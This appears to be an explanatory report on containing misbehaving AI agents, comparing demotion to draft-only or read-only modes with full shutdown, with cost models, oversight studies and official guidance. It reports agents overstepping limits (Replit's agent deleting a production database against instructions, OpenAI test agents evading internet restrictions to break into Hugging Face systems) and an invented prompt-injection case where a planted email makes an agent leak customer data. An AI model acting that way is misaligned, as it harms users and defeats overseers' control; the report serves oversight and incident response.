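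The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests making errors visible wherever software can detect them. A program can compare a proposed refund with the price of the order and, if the refund is higher, put a red warning on the draft or reject it before a person sees it. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The human testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so their review added very little. In an earlier test, however, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

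Missing information is harder to detect than wrong information. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed that the reply about the sick child failed to address the emergency. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same problem in AI models that checked notes of medical consultations for accuracy and completeness. In one configuration, a model flagged 59% of the notes with added or altered facts but only 5% of those with something missing, about the same as its false-alarm rate on complete notes. Detection of omissions rose to about 25%, with few false alarms, when the software first listed the facts from the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. A support team could similarly give reviewers a short list of what every refund message must contain, such as the amount, the date and whether the customer has to return the item.

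Other common suggestions have less evidence. Lijo's model predicts that reviewers miss fewer errors when drafts come with sources and marked-up changes, because checking is quicker, but his experiment didn't test this. Requiring reviewers to type a reason for each approval might slow them down enough to think, but they might also start pasting the same reason every time. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan tried this requirement.

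### Does carrying out the action make people check more?

It seems plausible that people take more care over a refund they issue themselves than over one they only approve, but none of the experiments described here directly compares draft-only mode with approval mode.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises the closest evidence, a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The method of oversight affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well users could correct those actions. This gives some reason to doubt that changing an agent's mode would do much to help reviewers catch its mistakes.

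The doctors' study supports the same conclusion. Doctors had to send each reply themselves, but for each faulty draft, more than a third still sent it unchanged. When carrying out a draft takes one click, draft-only mode probably feels much like approval mode to the reviewer. The difference may be greater when the reviewer has to open the order, look up the price and type in the amount, because the order screen could show an error that isn't visible in the draft. But typing also takes time and introduces new mistakes, and a tired reviewer may just copy the agent's figure.

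A company could test this on its own staff by sending the same drafts, some with planted errors, to two randomly chosen groups. One group would approve the drafts with a button, and the other would carry them out by hand.

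## What does degraded service cost compared with full shutdown?

In the invented example of the support agent, a full shutdown costs about $3,000 an hour in staff time and draft-only mode costs about $400. Draft-only mode is therefore cheaper unless the agent does more than $2,600 of damage an hour in that mode. Both figures assume that the company can find enough staff at short notice, and many companies can't.

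### The "second incident" argument

Stopping an agent also stops any work that depends on it. Olivier (2026), in *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch*, argues that this can create a second incident on top of the one the operator wanted to prevent. If a hospital shuts down an agent that handles patient referrals, the referrals stop. If an insurer shuts down an agent that helps settle claims, a backlog builds up while regulatory deadlines still apply. Somebody has to finish the agent's half-done work by hand, perhaps at night. Olivier would instead "dim" the agent, taking it off the most sensitive systems first and restricting it further if the fault persists.

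Olivier writes for Cerbos, which sells software for controlling what agents may do. His examples are plausible but hypothetical, and he doesn't describe an actual shutdown that caused a second incident. NHI Mgmt Group, which sells training in managing software identities, makes the same argument but takes it from Cerbos, so it adds no independent support.

Sellers of shutdown tools have a commercial interest too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reports that the business software company ServiceNow wants to be the kill switch for companies' agents. MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch but also argues against stopping more than necessary. Its customers can stop one request, one conversation, one agent or, in an emergency, everything.

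In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, tells companies to expect effects on customers and extra work for staff when they remove an agent. He is describing a planned retirement, in which the company first audits the agent's last 60 days of activity and finds out who depends on it. An emergency shutdown leaves no time for these checks, so the disruption would probably be worse. This argument against full shutdown is much weaker for an agent that nothing else depends on, such as one that suggests headlines for a marketing team.

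### Putting a price on each mode

An operator can compare modes by adding up three costs for each hour:

**Hourly cost = staff cost + cost of unserved requests + expected residual harm**

Staff cost covers the people who review drafts or do the agent's work by hand. Unserved requests are those nobody deals with in that hour, and the company may lose customers, owe compensation or miss a deadline as a result. Expected residual harm is the damage the agent could still do, with each type weighted by its probability.

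Suppose staff cost $30 an hour and take six minutes to handle each of the support agent's 1,000 hourly requests by hand, or two minutes to review and carry out a draft. These figures are invented too. In the degraded modes, only the 400 record changes and refunds need staff. If the company has enough staff to serve everyone, the modes compare as follows.

| Mode | Requests that need staff | Minutes each | Staff needed | Staff cost per hour |
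|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-only mode | 400 | 2 | 13.3 | $400 |
| Read-only mode | 400 | 6 | 40 | $1,200 |
| Full shutdown | 1,000 | 6 | 100 | $3,000 |

Approval mode would cost about the same as draft-only mode, or slightly less, because the agent carries out the approved actions itself.

Draft-only mode saves $2,600 an hour compared with shutdown. Of that, $1,800 comes from answering the 600 questions, which the agent also does in read-only mode, and $800 comes from the drafts.

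Errors that still cause harm in degraded mode reduce these savings. With the invented figures from earlier sections, wrong answers cost $160 an hour in either degraded mode. In draft-only mode, if reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the drafts, eight wrong actions still go out each hour at $80 each, adding $640. The total is then $1,200 an hour for draft-only mode and $1,360 for read-only mode.

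Draft-only mode's cost advantage is narrow. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, it costs the same as read-only mode. If they catch a third, as the doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies did, draft-only mode costs about $1,600. The calculation assumes that staff make no mistakes when they work by hand, which favours read-only mode and shutdown.

Ordinary errors don't justify a shutdown in this example. Even if reviewers caught nothing, draft-only mode would cost $2,160 an hour, less than the $3,000 for shutdown. But a small chance of a very large loss could justify one. With reviewers catching 60% of errors, draft-only mode is $1,800 an hour cheaper than shutdown. If a leak of customer data would cost $500,000, a 0.36% chance of one each hour (about one in 280) would cancel that advantage. Few operators could estimate a probability that small just after an incident, so the formula can't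 settle such a case. Still, the example shows that the risk of a leak matters far more to the decision than the number of wrong refunds.

The hourly figures also leave out the cost of building the degraded mode. If the separate credentials, draft queue and review screens cost $50,000, an advantage of $1,800 an hour would recover that after about 28 hours of use. With two four-hour incidents a year, reaching 28 hours would take three and a half years. A company with a twentieth of the traffic would need more than 550 hours of use to recover the same cost, and might sensibly shut its agent down whenever it misbehaves.

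### How realistic are the staffing figures?

Two large studies looked at AI assistants that gave customer support staff suggestions they could use, edit or ignore. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support staff at a business software company, which introduced its assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week randomised trial in early 2024 with 5,940 fairly new support staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. About half of them received an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution.

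Six minutes is a reasonable estimate for handling a simple retail request by hand. Alibaba's staff dealt with refunds, exchanges and similar problems in chats that averaged just under eight minutes, but they usually had two or three chats open at once and spent less than five minutes active in each. Technical support takes much longer. At the software company, chats lasted about 43 minutes before it introduced the assistant, and each employee handled 2.4 an hour. At that rate, a company that shut down an agent handling 1,000 requests an hour would need about 417 staff, at a cost of $12,500 an hour.

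Two minutes per draft is harder to defend, because it is only right if a draft saves two-thirds of the work. At the software company, the assistant shortened chats by 8.5% and raised the number of issues staff resolved per hour by 15%. At Alibaba, access to the assistant shortened chats by only 1.1%, or about six seconds. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would shorten them by 4.2%. The assistant helped staff identify the customer's problem faster, but that was a small part of the chat. Staff also had to get sellers or internal systems to approve the solution, which a draft doesn't speed up.

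If drafts raised the support team's output by only 15%, draft-only mode would need about 35 staff instead of 13.3. It would cost about $1,040 an hour, $160 less than read-only mode, and missed errors could easily cost more than the $160 saved. The true gain is probably larger than 15%, because staff in these studies still conducted the whole conversation. A demoted agent has already talked to the customer and looked up the order, so the reviewer has less to do.

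Rejected drafts also take time. If reviewers reject a share *r* of the drafts and then do those requests by hand, the average time per request is 2 + 6*r* minutes. Rejecting 10% raises the average to 2.6 minutes and the staff cost of draft-only mode to $520. If reviewers reject two-thirds, the drafts save no staff time. Staff at the software company followed 38% of the suggestions, and Alibaba's staff used the assistant in about 22% of chats. Ignoring a suggested sentence is quicker than rejecting a refund, and current models probably write better drafts than these assistants did. But an operator who has just demoted an agent for proposing bad refunds should expect reviewers to reject more than usual.

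The largest saving, from the 600 questions, depends on how many customers the agent satisfies without help. If half of those customers still ask for a person afterwards, the company needs 30 more staff, which raises the cost to $2,100 an hour in read-only mode and $1,300 in draft-only mode. Some customers return whoever answers them. At Alibaba, 38% of customers returned with the same issue within three days of a chat handled by a person, and the assistant made no significant difference to that rate. The company should therefore compare how often customers return after answers from the agent and from its staff. It can collect both numbers during normal operation.

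Neither study suggests that the best staff would gain much speed if a manager assigned them to review drafts during an incident. At the software company, the least skilled fifth of staff resolved 36% more issues per hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more and their quality fell slightly. At Alibaba, the fifth of staff with the highest customer ratings before the trial received lower ratings once they had the assistant, and their customers came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how these staff divided their attention between chats. Experienced reviewers may still catch more errors, so a company could reserve them for large refunds and unusual requests and let newer staff handle routine drafts.

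Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined outages of the assistant, which bear on whether staff can cope with a sudden shutdown. During outages, staff who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than before they had it, while those with only a month's use were hardly faster. The estimates are noisy, and outages may have coincided with unusual chats. These staff had also kept talking to customers every day, whereas a company whose agent handles nearly everything may have few practised staff left. New recruits wouldn't fill the gap quickly. Without the assistant, new staff at the software company resolved about 1.8 issues an hour and took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5.

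### When there aren't enough reviewers

Few companies have 100 spare staff, or even 14, to take over when an agent fails. Suppose the company can find only 10. They cost $300 an hour in every mode, so the modes differ in how many requests go unserved.

| Mode | Served by the agent alone | Served with staff | Unserved per hour | Staff cost plus $5 per unserved request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-only mode | 600 | 300 | 100 | $800 |
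| Read-only mode | 600 | 100 | 300 | $1,800 |
| Full shutdown | 0 | 100 | 900 | $4,800 |

At an invented price of $5, draft-only mode is better than shutdown unless the harm it still causes exceeds $4,000 an hour, so a shortage of staff strengthens the case for keeping the agent running.

But the queue of drafts grows by 100 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 800 drafts are waiting, and the next customer will wait two hours and 40 minutes. To keep up, the reviewers would have to spend 90 seconds on each draft instead of two minutes, and they would probably miss more errors. Some drafts will also be out of date by the time anyone reads them, because the customer will have cancelled the order or phoned to complain.

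Even 14 reviewers could fall behind. They can clear 420 drafts an hour, barely more than the average of 400 that arrive, so a busy half-hour leaves a queue that takes a long time to clear.

Demoting only the faulty task is often better than finding more reviewers. If the agent makes mistakes with refunds but not with record changes, staff need to review only the 100 refunds, which takes 3.3 reviewers and costs $100 an hour. A company with 10 reviewers could spend up to six minutes on each refund, but if reviews take that long, staff might as well do the refunds by hand.

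### Waymo's blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's driverless taxis responded. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed responses and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

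City officials later described the consequences at a public hearing. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), more than 1,500 cars stood still for at least two minutes, and an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo's data for a similar figure, but it counts stoppages rather than cars, so some cars may be counted more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo had earlier told state regulators that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

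A car that waits for a person's confirmation before crossing has much in common with an agent in approval mode, but the comparison isn't exact. Nobody had reduced the cars' permissions, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car can reject its remote assistants' advice.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This figure doesn't date from the blackout, but such a ratio can work only if few cars need help at once. Outsiders can't easily judge how much spare capacity the industry has. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene.

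A support team could face the same kind of surge. If a storm closes a courier's main warehouse, thousands of customers may ask for refunds in one afternoon. The storm may also have confused the agent and led the operator to demote it, so the extra drafts would arrive just when every draft needed a reviewer. Planning for the average of 400 drafts an hour would leave the team far short of reviewers.

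To reduce the number of requests, Waymo updated its cars with information about power outages so that they could cross more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many people it had added. The equivalent of the first change for the support agent would be to let a program approve refunds it can fully check, such as those for parcels the courier has reported lost, and leave the rest to people.

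The blackout also shows a limit of the cost formula. A refund request waiting in a queue mainly inconveniences one customer, but a waiting car can block an ambulance. Much of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will underestimate it. For some agents, waiting for a person is dangerous, and neither approval mode nor a sudden stop is safe unless the agent first finishes or secures what it is doing. Waymo's cars, for example, had to park before the company could shut the service down.

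### The case for full shutdown

IT Brew describes the appeal of a kill switch as a chance to pause, assess the damage and work out why the agent misbehaved. A short pause is also fairly cheap. In the invented example with enough staff, 15 minutes of shutdown costs $650 more in staff time than 15 minutes of draft-only mode. That would be worth paying if the operator can't yet tell a harmless error from an attack.

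Shutdown is also simpler to verify. The operator mainly needs to confirm that the agent and any helpers it started have stopped producing text and calling tools, whereas a demotion requires testing each withdrawn tool, looking for old sessions and tokens, and finding the programs that read the agent's answers. Verifying a shutdown still takes some care. According to guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cited in a Gulf News opinion article, emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

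Stopping the agent can also preserve evidence. An agent that keeps working adds conversations, saves new memories and replaces old drafts, which makes it harder to reconstruct its state at the time of the fault. If there is time, the operator should copy that state before stopping the agent, because ending a process can erase whatever it held in memory. Bourgault recommends deactivating an agent without deleting it, and archiving its prompts, reference articles and guardrails. In the same IT Brew article, Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight describes cleaning up after a retired agent almost as if it had never existed. Doing that after an incident would destroy evidence investigators need, though it may suit a planned retirement.

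Olivier argues that a gradual demotion leaves a better record, because the control software logs every permission change and every decision. This log would help establish what the agent was allowed to do, but it wouldn't necessarily capture what the agent had read or remembered when it went wrong. An operator who chooses demotion should therefore also save a copy of the agent's state.

A company that shuts down its agent stops adding to its liability for wrong answers. In either degraded mode, the support agent gives another 600 answers every hour, and under the Air Canada ruling, a company may have to pay for misleading ones. Shutdown doesn't affect legal claims over earlier answers, and it may create new ones if a contract or regulator requires the company to respond by a deadline, as with Olivier's insurance claims.

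Degraded modes also give a company a financial reason to delay repairs. Draft-only mode saves the company $2,600 an hour in staff costs compared with shutdown, or $62,400 a day. That saving shows up in the company's accounts, but some of the remaining harm falls on customers who may never complain. A manager could leave a faulty agent in draft-only mode for months without paying anyone to repair it. After a shutdown, the agent can't do further harm before it is repaired, and the cost of replacing it is hard to ignore.

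That cost creates a different pressure, because a company paying $3,000 an hour for extra staff may switch the agent back on too soon. A good fallback reduces the pressure. If ordinary help pages could answer half of the 600 questions, shutdown would need 70 staff instead of 100 and cost $2,100 an hour. Rules set in advance also help, since they leave less to the judgement of whoever is paying the bill. Gulf News cites an OpenAI rule that the company should pause the activity concerned after its most severe monitoring alerts, unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

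## When should an agent be demoted, when stopped, and when restored?

An operator should stop an agent that an outsider may be controlling, and demote one whose fault lies in a power the operator can take away. But an incident usually begins with a symptom, such as a refund that is too large, and the symptom could fit either description. The operator can narrow it down by asking five questions in this order:

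1. Could an outsider be controlling the agent? If so, or if nobody can quickly rule it out, stop the agent and any agents it started, and cancel their credentials.
2. Does anyone know the cause? If not, stop the agent briefly while someone copies its state and reads the logs.
3. Is the fault confined to one permission? If so, remove that permission. If it affects several, remove every power to write, send and pay.
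4. Could the remaining functions cause the same harm? If so, remove those as well. If that leaves the agent with nothing useful to do, shut it down.
5. Are there enough people to review drafts? If so, use draft-only mode for the affected task. If not, use read-only mode, because reviewers who can't keep up will start approving drafts unread.

The first question is whether an outsider controls the agent, because demotion relies on the agent using its remaining powers to do its job. An outsider will use those powers for whatever they still allow, and even a read-only agent can leak a customer's records.

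Stopping some agents is dangerous, as Waymo's stalled cars showed. When the answer to one of these questions is to stop such an agent, its operators have to bring the work to a safe point first.

### Three invented incidents

The table applies the questions to three invented incidents with the same customer-support agent.

| Question | Wrong refund amounts | Hijacked agent | Unexplained record changes |
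|---|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider be in control? | No sign of it | Yes | Nobody can rule it out |
| Does anyone know the cause? | Yes, a sale | Yes, a planted email | No |
| Is the fault confined to one permission? | Yes, refunds | No | It looks that way, but the logs disagree |
| Could the remaining functions cause the same harm? | Partly, by quoting wrong amounts | Yes, by leaking data in answers | Nobody knows |
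| Are there enough reviewers? | Yes | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter yet |
| Response | Draft-only mode for refunds, full autonomy for the rest | Full shutdown | Short shutdown, then read-only mode |

In the first incident, the finance team finds on Monday that the agent has paid 30 refunds larger than the customers' original payments. The agent has been refunding the list price since a sale began on Friday. The operator puts refunds, store credit and discount codes into draft-only mode, which requires three or four reviewers, and leaves everything else unchanged. Since the operator knows the cause, a program can also reject any refund above the price the customer paid. The agent may still quote the wrong amount in conversation, so the harness should supply the correct amount from the order record.

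The response would change if all 30 refunds had gone to the same three payment cards, because somebody might have learned how to make the agent overpay. So the operator should check who benefited from a fault before deciding that it was accidental.

In the second incident, a staff member notices that one of the agent's answers contains an image whose web address includes another customer's order number. According to the log, the agent had just read an email with hidden instructions. Read-only mode wouldn't stop this leak, because the agent could still look up orders and write answers, which is all the leak requires. The operator first cuts the agent's network access, which ends the leak without erasing the agent's memory. Then the operator copies that memory, stops the agent, cancels its credentials and holds back its saved conversations so the billing agent can't act on them. The operator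 stops the whole agent because it reads a shared mailbox and carries memories between conversations, so the hidden instructions may have reached other conversations. If they couldn't have, stopping only the affected conversation would be enough.

In the third incident, 40 delivery addresses change overnight. The order database attributes all 40 changes to the agent's login, but the harness recorded only 15. Another program may be using the login, a thief may have stolen it, or the agent may have found a way around the harness. Removing the address tool from the harness would prevent only changes made through the harness, so the operator cancels the login and stops the agent while staff compare the logs.

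The database's log is better evidence here than the agent's own account. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim, and to keep the receiving system's log where the agent can't reach it.

After half an hour, the staff find that an old address-cleanup program shares the agent's login and made the 25 changes. The agent made the other 15 at customers' request. It did nothing wrong, but it shouldn't get the shared login back. It returns in read-only mode with its own login, and can change addresses again once the operator has tested the new login. If the staff had found no explanation, the agent would have had to stay off, because an outsider might still have been involved.

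### Removing permissions in stages or all at once

Security advisers disagree about how much access to remove first. According to *How do organisations know when an AI agent should be restricted*, by NHIMG (the training company also called NHI Mgmt Group), some organisations revoke an agent's access completely whenever it breaches a limit on regulated data, such as medical records. Others first remove its write access, then restrict its tools, and only later revoke its identity. NHIMG says there is no universal standard and suggests basing the choice on how sensitive the task is, whether the company can reverse the action, and how good the monitoring is.

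The staged approach removes write access first and read access last, which is the wrong order for a data leak. If an agent is showing medical records to the wrong people, the harm comes from its read access. The company also can't undo a disclosure, which is a strong argument for revoking the agent's access immediately.

The weak point of immediate revocation is that legitimate work can trigger it. NHIMG suggests thresholds such as access to regulated data above a set volume. A support agent could exceed that limit because a product recall brought in ten times the usual number of customers, and it would go offline when they most needed it. An operator can often get most of the benefit of both approaches by immediately cutting off the agent's access to regulated records while letting it keep answering from the public help pages.

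Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't determine how far an AI incident extends may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". The third incident is an example. If the agent had used its own login from the start, the operator could have seen within minutes that another program made the changes, and the agent could have stayed on.

According to ETN, Check Point would base the response on why the agent misbehaved. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, Check Point wants it stopped immediately and automatically, because people can't react at machine speed. It considers overzealous agents, which go too far in pursuing their assigned task, much more common. They might delete files or fetch data from sources they have no permission to use. Check Point would block the dangerous action and steer these agents towards a safe alternative. It also warns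 that users will find ways around security tools that interrupt their work too readily.

The distinction is useful but has limits. During an internal security test at OpenAI, overzealous agents got around their internet restrictions and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider had hijacked them, but once an agent is breaking into another company's systems, its operator has as much reason to stop it as if a criminal were controlling it. Steering suits an overzealous agent when the damage so far is small and the block on the dangerous action is certain to hold.

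### What official guidance says about partial disablement

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents like the ones in the OpenAI test. The document's title refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

The practices concern agents that compromise their operator's controls by taking significant "uninstructed" actions. As the National Law Review explains, the agencies count anything an agent does because of a prompt injection as instructed. Their definition of an incident therefore excludes agents hijacked in this way, which are the ones for which Check Point most wants a kill switch.

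For incidents within the definition, the agencies favour stopping the agent. They recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and revoking the credentials the agent accessed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for failures of the monitoring system as well as for misbehaviour. The agencies also recommend having ways to "block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity, which leaves room for partial disablement. The practices are written mainly for companies that train and evaluate highly capable agents, where stopping an agent is less disruptive because no customer is waiting for an answer.

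The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but Mitiga's co-founder sees a gap in them for that use. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. That list omits identities and access tokens, which are mostly what an operator changes in a demotion. A company that monitored only those four layers might not notice that a withdrawn permission still worked. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps, but the criticism is sound.

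NIST comes closer to discussing demotion in a separate report, IR 8621, which summarises a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, the participants discussed why isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach many tools and connected services. IR 8621 identifies "authorization-scoped containment", or limiting what the agent has authority to do wherever it runs, as an area that needs more attention. For example, an operator could withdraw the support agent's refund permission from every system that accepts it.

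The report doesn't oblige anyone to do this. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main incident response guide, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, but has set no deadlines. The guide has covered partial containment before. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, a commercial summary of an edition NIST has since replaced, lists the criteria for choosing a containment strategy, including the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the need to keep a service available, and whether the measure contains the incident partly or fully. An operator choosing between demotion and shutdown has to weigh the same things.

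The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on the ability to stop an agent. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its advice that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. To follow this advice, a company must be able to stop its agent but need not be able to demote it. The NCSC also allows for reduced modes. It tells organisations to decide how much autonomy each agent needs and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, to reassess regularly whether that autonomy is proportionate to the risk. The advice dates from 20 August 2026, and the NCSC intends to replace it with formal guidance.

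*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) offers the clearest official support for demotion. Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and NSA (2026) announced its release on 30 April. The agencies recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also recommend that operators roll back autonomy and access after failures, and that agents be designed to keep working in part when some functions fail.

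The same guidance recommends that agents stop and refer the matter to a person in uncertain situations. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent stops only the task in doubt, though the agencies don't say this explicitly. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly might never have let its support agent pay refunds.

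All of this guidance is voluntary, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so it wouldn't normally apply to a retailer's support agent. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene in their operation or interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Demotion would plausibly count as intervening, but Article 14 doesn't require a degraded mode.

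The words "safe state" matter for half-finished work, such as an order marked as refunded before the refund has been paid. A provider would need to show that its stop procedure handles such cases. These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

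### What xAI and Replit took away

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users of the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI deleted posts and suspended Grok's public text replies. For a time Grok answered in public only with images, though users could still chat with it privately. On 12 July xAI blamed a change to code that fed instructions to the public bot, and said the language model was not at fault. The code had been live for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI removed it, reworked that part of the system, and restored the text replies.

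Grok's answers did the damage, so read-only mode would not have helped. xAI instead withdrew the channel where the whole public could see them. This was enough only if the private chats didn't share the fault. According to xAI's explanation, they probably didn't, but an operator who restricts one channel before finding the cause has to guess whether the others are affected.

Replit's changes in the same month were mostly preventive. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database, even though he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones and was working on a chat-only mode in which users could plan without risking their code.

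The chat-only mode was therefore a future option for users, and Replit didn't impose it on the agent that had caused the damage. Separating the databases probably did more to prevent a repeat, because it doesn't depend on the user choosing the safer mode. The agent could still write and test code, but its ordinary work no longer touched live data.

### Automatic demotion

xAI and Replit both acted after people had noticed the damage. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, and NHIMG argues that crossing a threshold should trigger a restriction without waiting for anyone to review it.

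In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's automated check replaces most approval prompts. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it set a limit of three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. An agent that reaches the limit has to go back to asking the user for approval. If it is running in a script with no user present, the software ends the session instead.

Reaching the limit of three blocks in a row suggests that an agent keeps trying to get around a refusal, while reaching the limit of 20 in a session suggests that it often strays from its task. If the check wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions at random, an agent would take about 2,000 harmless actions to collect 20 blocks, and the chance that any particular three in a row would all be blocked would be one in a million. In practice, false alarms cluster because an agent that is wrongly blocked often tries something similar next.

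An operator could set a threshold for the support agent's refunds in the same way. Suppose the program that compares refunds with the price paid normally blocks 0.5% of them, and the agent proposes 100 refunds an hour. The table shows two possible rules for switching refunds to draft-only mode. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Rule | False alarms at the normal 0.5% | Chance of catching a rise to 5% within an hour |
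|---|---|---|
| Three blocks in an hour | About one every three days | 88% |
| Five blocks in an hour | About one every eight months | 56% |

A false alarm under the stricter rule is cheap, because reviewing all the refunds costs about $100 an hour and the agent continues its other work. If the same rule triggered a full shutdown, at $3,000 an hour, the operator would have good reason to prefer a threshold of five blocks. Automatic demotion can therefore be more sensitive than automatic shutdown, provided reviewers are on duty when it happens.

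A threshold responds only to errors that software detects. This one would catch the sale-price refunds, but not a correctly calculated refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one. An outsider could also deliberately trigger it by sending a few requests that the program is sure to block. Counting the different customers affected as well as the blocks would make that harder.

### Giving permissions back

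Restoring an agent should take longer than demoting it, and a person should make the decision. The harness that Lin and colleagues built raises an agent's limit again after a period of safe behaviour. Such a period would be weak evidence for the support agent, because it can't issue refunds in read-only mode. A week without wrong refunds therefore doesn't show that anyone has fixed the fault. ASD's ACSC and its partners would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

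The October practices set out good conditions for restarting an agent, even for companies outside their main audience. According to the National Law Review, operators should rebuild the agent from verified versions and confirm that the monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms and permission restrictions all work. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Someone then records the decision and the remaining risk. The agencies want senior leaders to be satisfied with that risk before anything resumes.

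To replay the hijacking of the support agent, the operator would give the planted email to a test copy that has only fictitious customer records. The operator should also try several rewordings, because the next attacker won't send the same email. For the wrong refunds, the operator can run the 30 orders again and compare the amounts.

The operator also has to clear the work that built up during the demotion. A customer's conversation may still show an $80 refund request as open after a staff member has paid it. If the agent reads that conversation after regaining its refund tool, it may pay the customer again. The operator can prevent this by marking each finished request in the order record, which the agent will check before paying.

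Permissions should come back one at a time, so that if errors return the operator knows which one to withdraw. A sensible order starts with actions the company can easily reverse. After an incident that led to read-only mode, the support agent might go through these steps:

1. It drafts record changes and refunds, and staff carry them out.
2. It changes delivery addresses by itself, since staff can change them back until the parcel leaves.
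3. It issues refunds after a staff member approves each one.
4. It issues refunds of up to $20 by itself and asks for approval above that.
5. It gets its former refund limit back.

The NCSC suggests running autonomous agents during office hours at first and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The same caution makes sense at steps 2 and 4, where the agent starts acting without review.

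The drafts from the first step provide the evidence for later steps, because staff decide what to do with each request after the agent has proposed an answer. The acceptance rate, which is the share of drafts that staff carry out and the measure many companies would look at first, can overstate the agent's accuracy. Reviewers may miss errors, and the software may count a draft as accepted even after a staff member has changed the amount.

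The acceptance rate can overstate how accurate an agent's drafts are, so it is better to compare each draft's customer, order, amount and reason with what staff finally did. Suppose staff carry out 97 of 100 refund drafts but correct the amount in six of them, and a later audit finds that three of the unchanged refunds were wrong. The acceptance rate is 97%, but staff left only 91% of the drafts unchanged, and only 88% were right as written.

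Even this comparison favours the agent, because staff see its figure before they choose their own. The radiologists who were shown wrong suggestions while rating mammograms did much worse than they should have, and a support worker may be just as easily swayed. To avoid this, the company can hide the draft for a random sample of requests, let staff decide unaided, and compare the results afterwards. It should also give some of these requests to two members of staff. If they agree on only 93%, an agent that matches them on 91% is doing about as well as a colleague would.

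The company then needs a standard for ending the review. On cost alone, review is worth keeping as long as the errors it prevents cost more than the reviewers do:

**Review pays if: error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of reviewing one draft**

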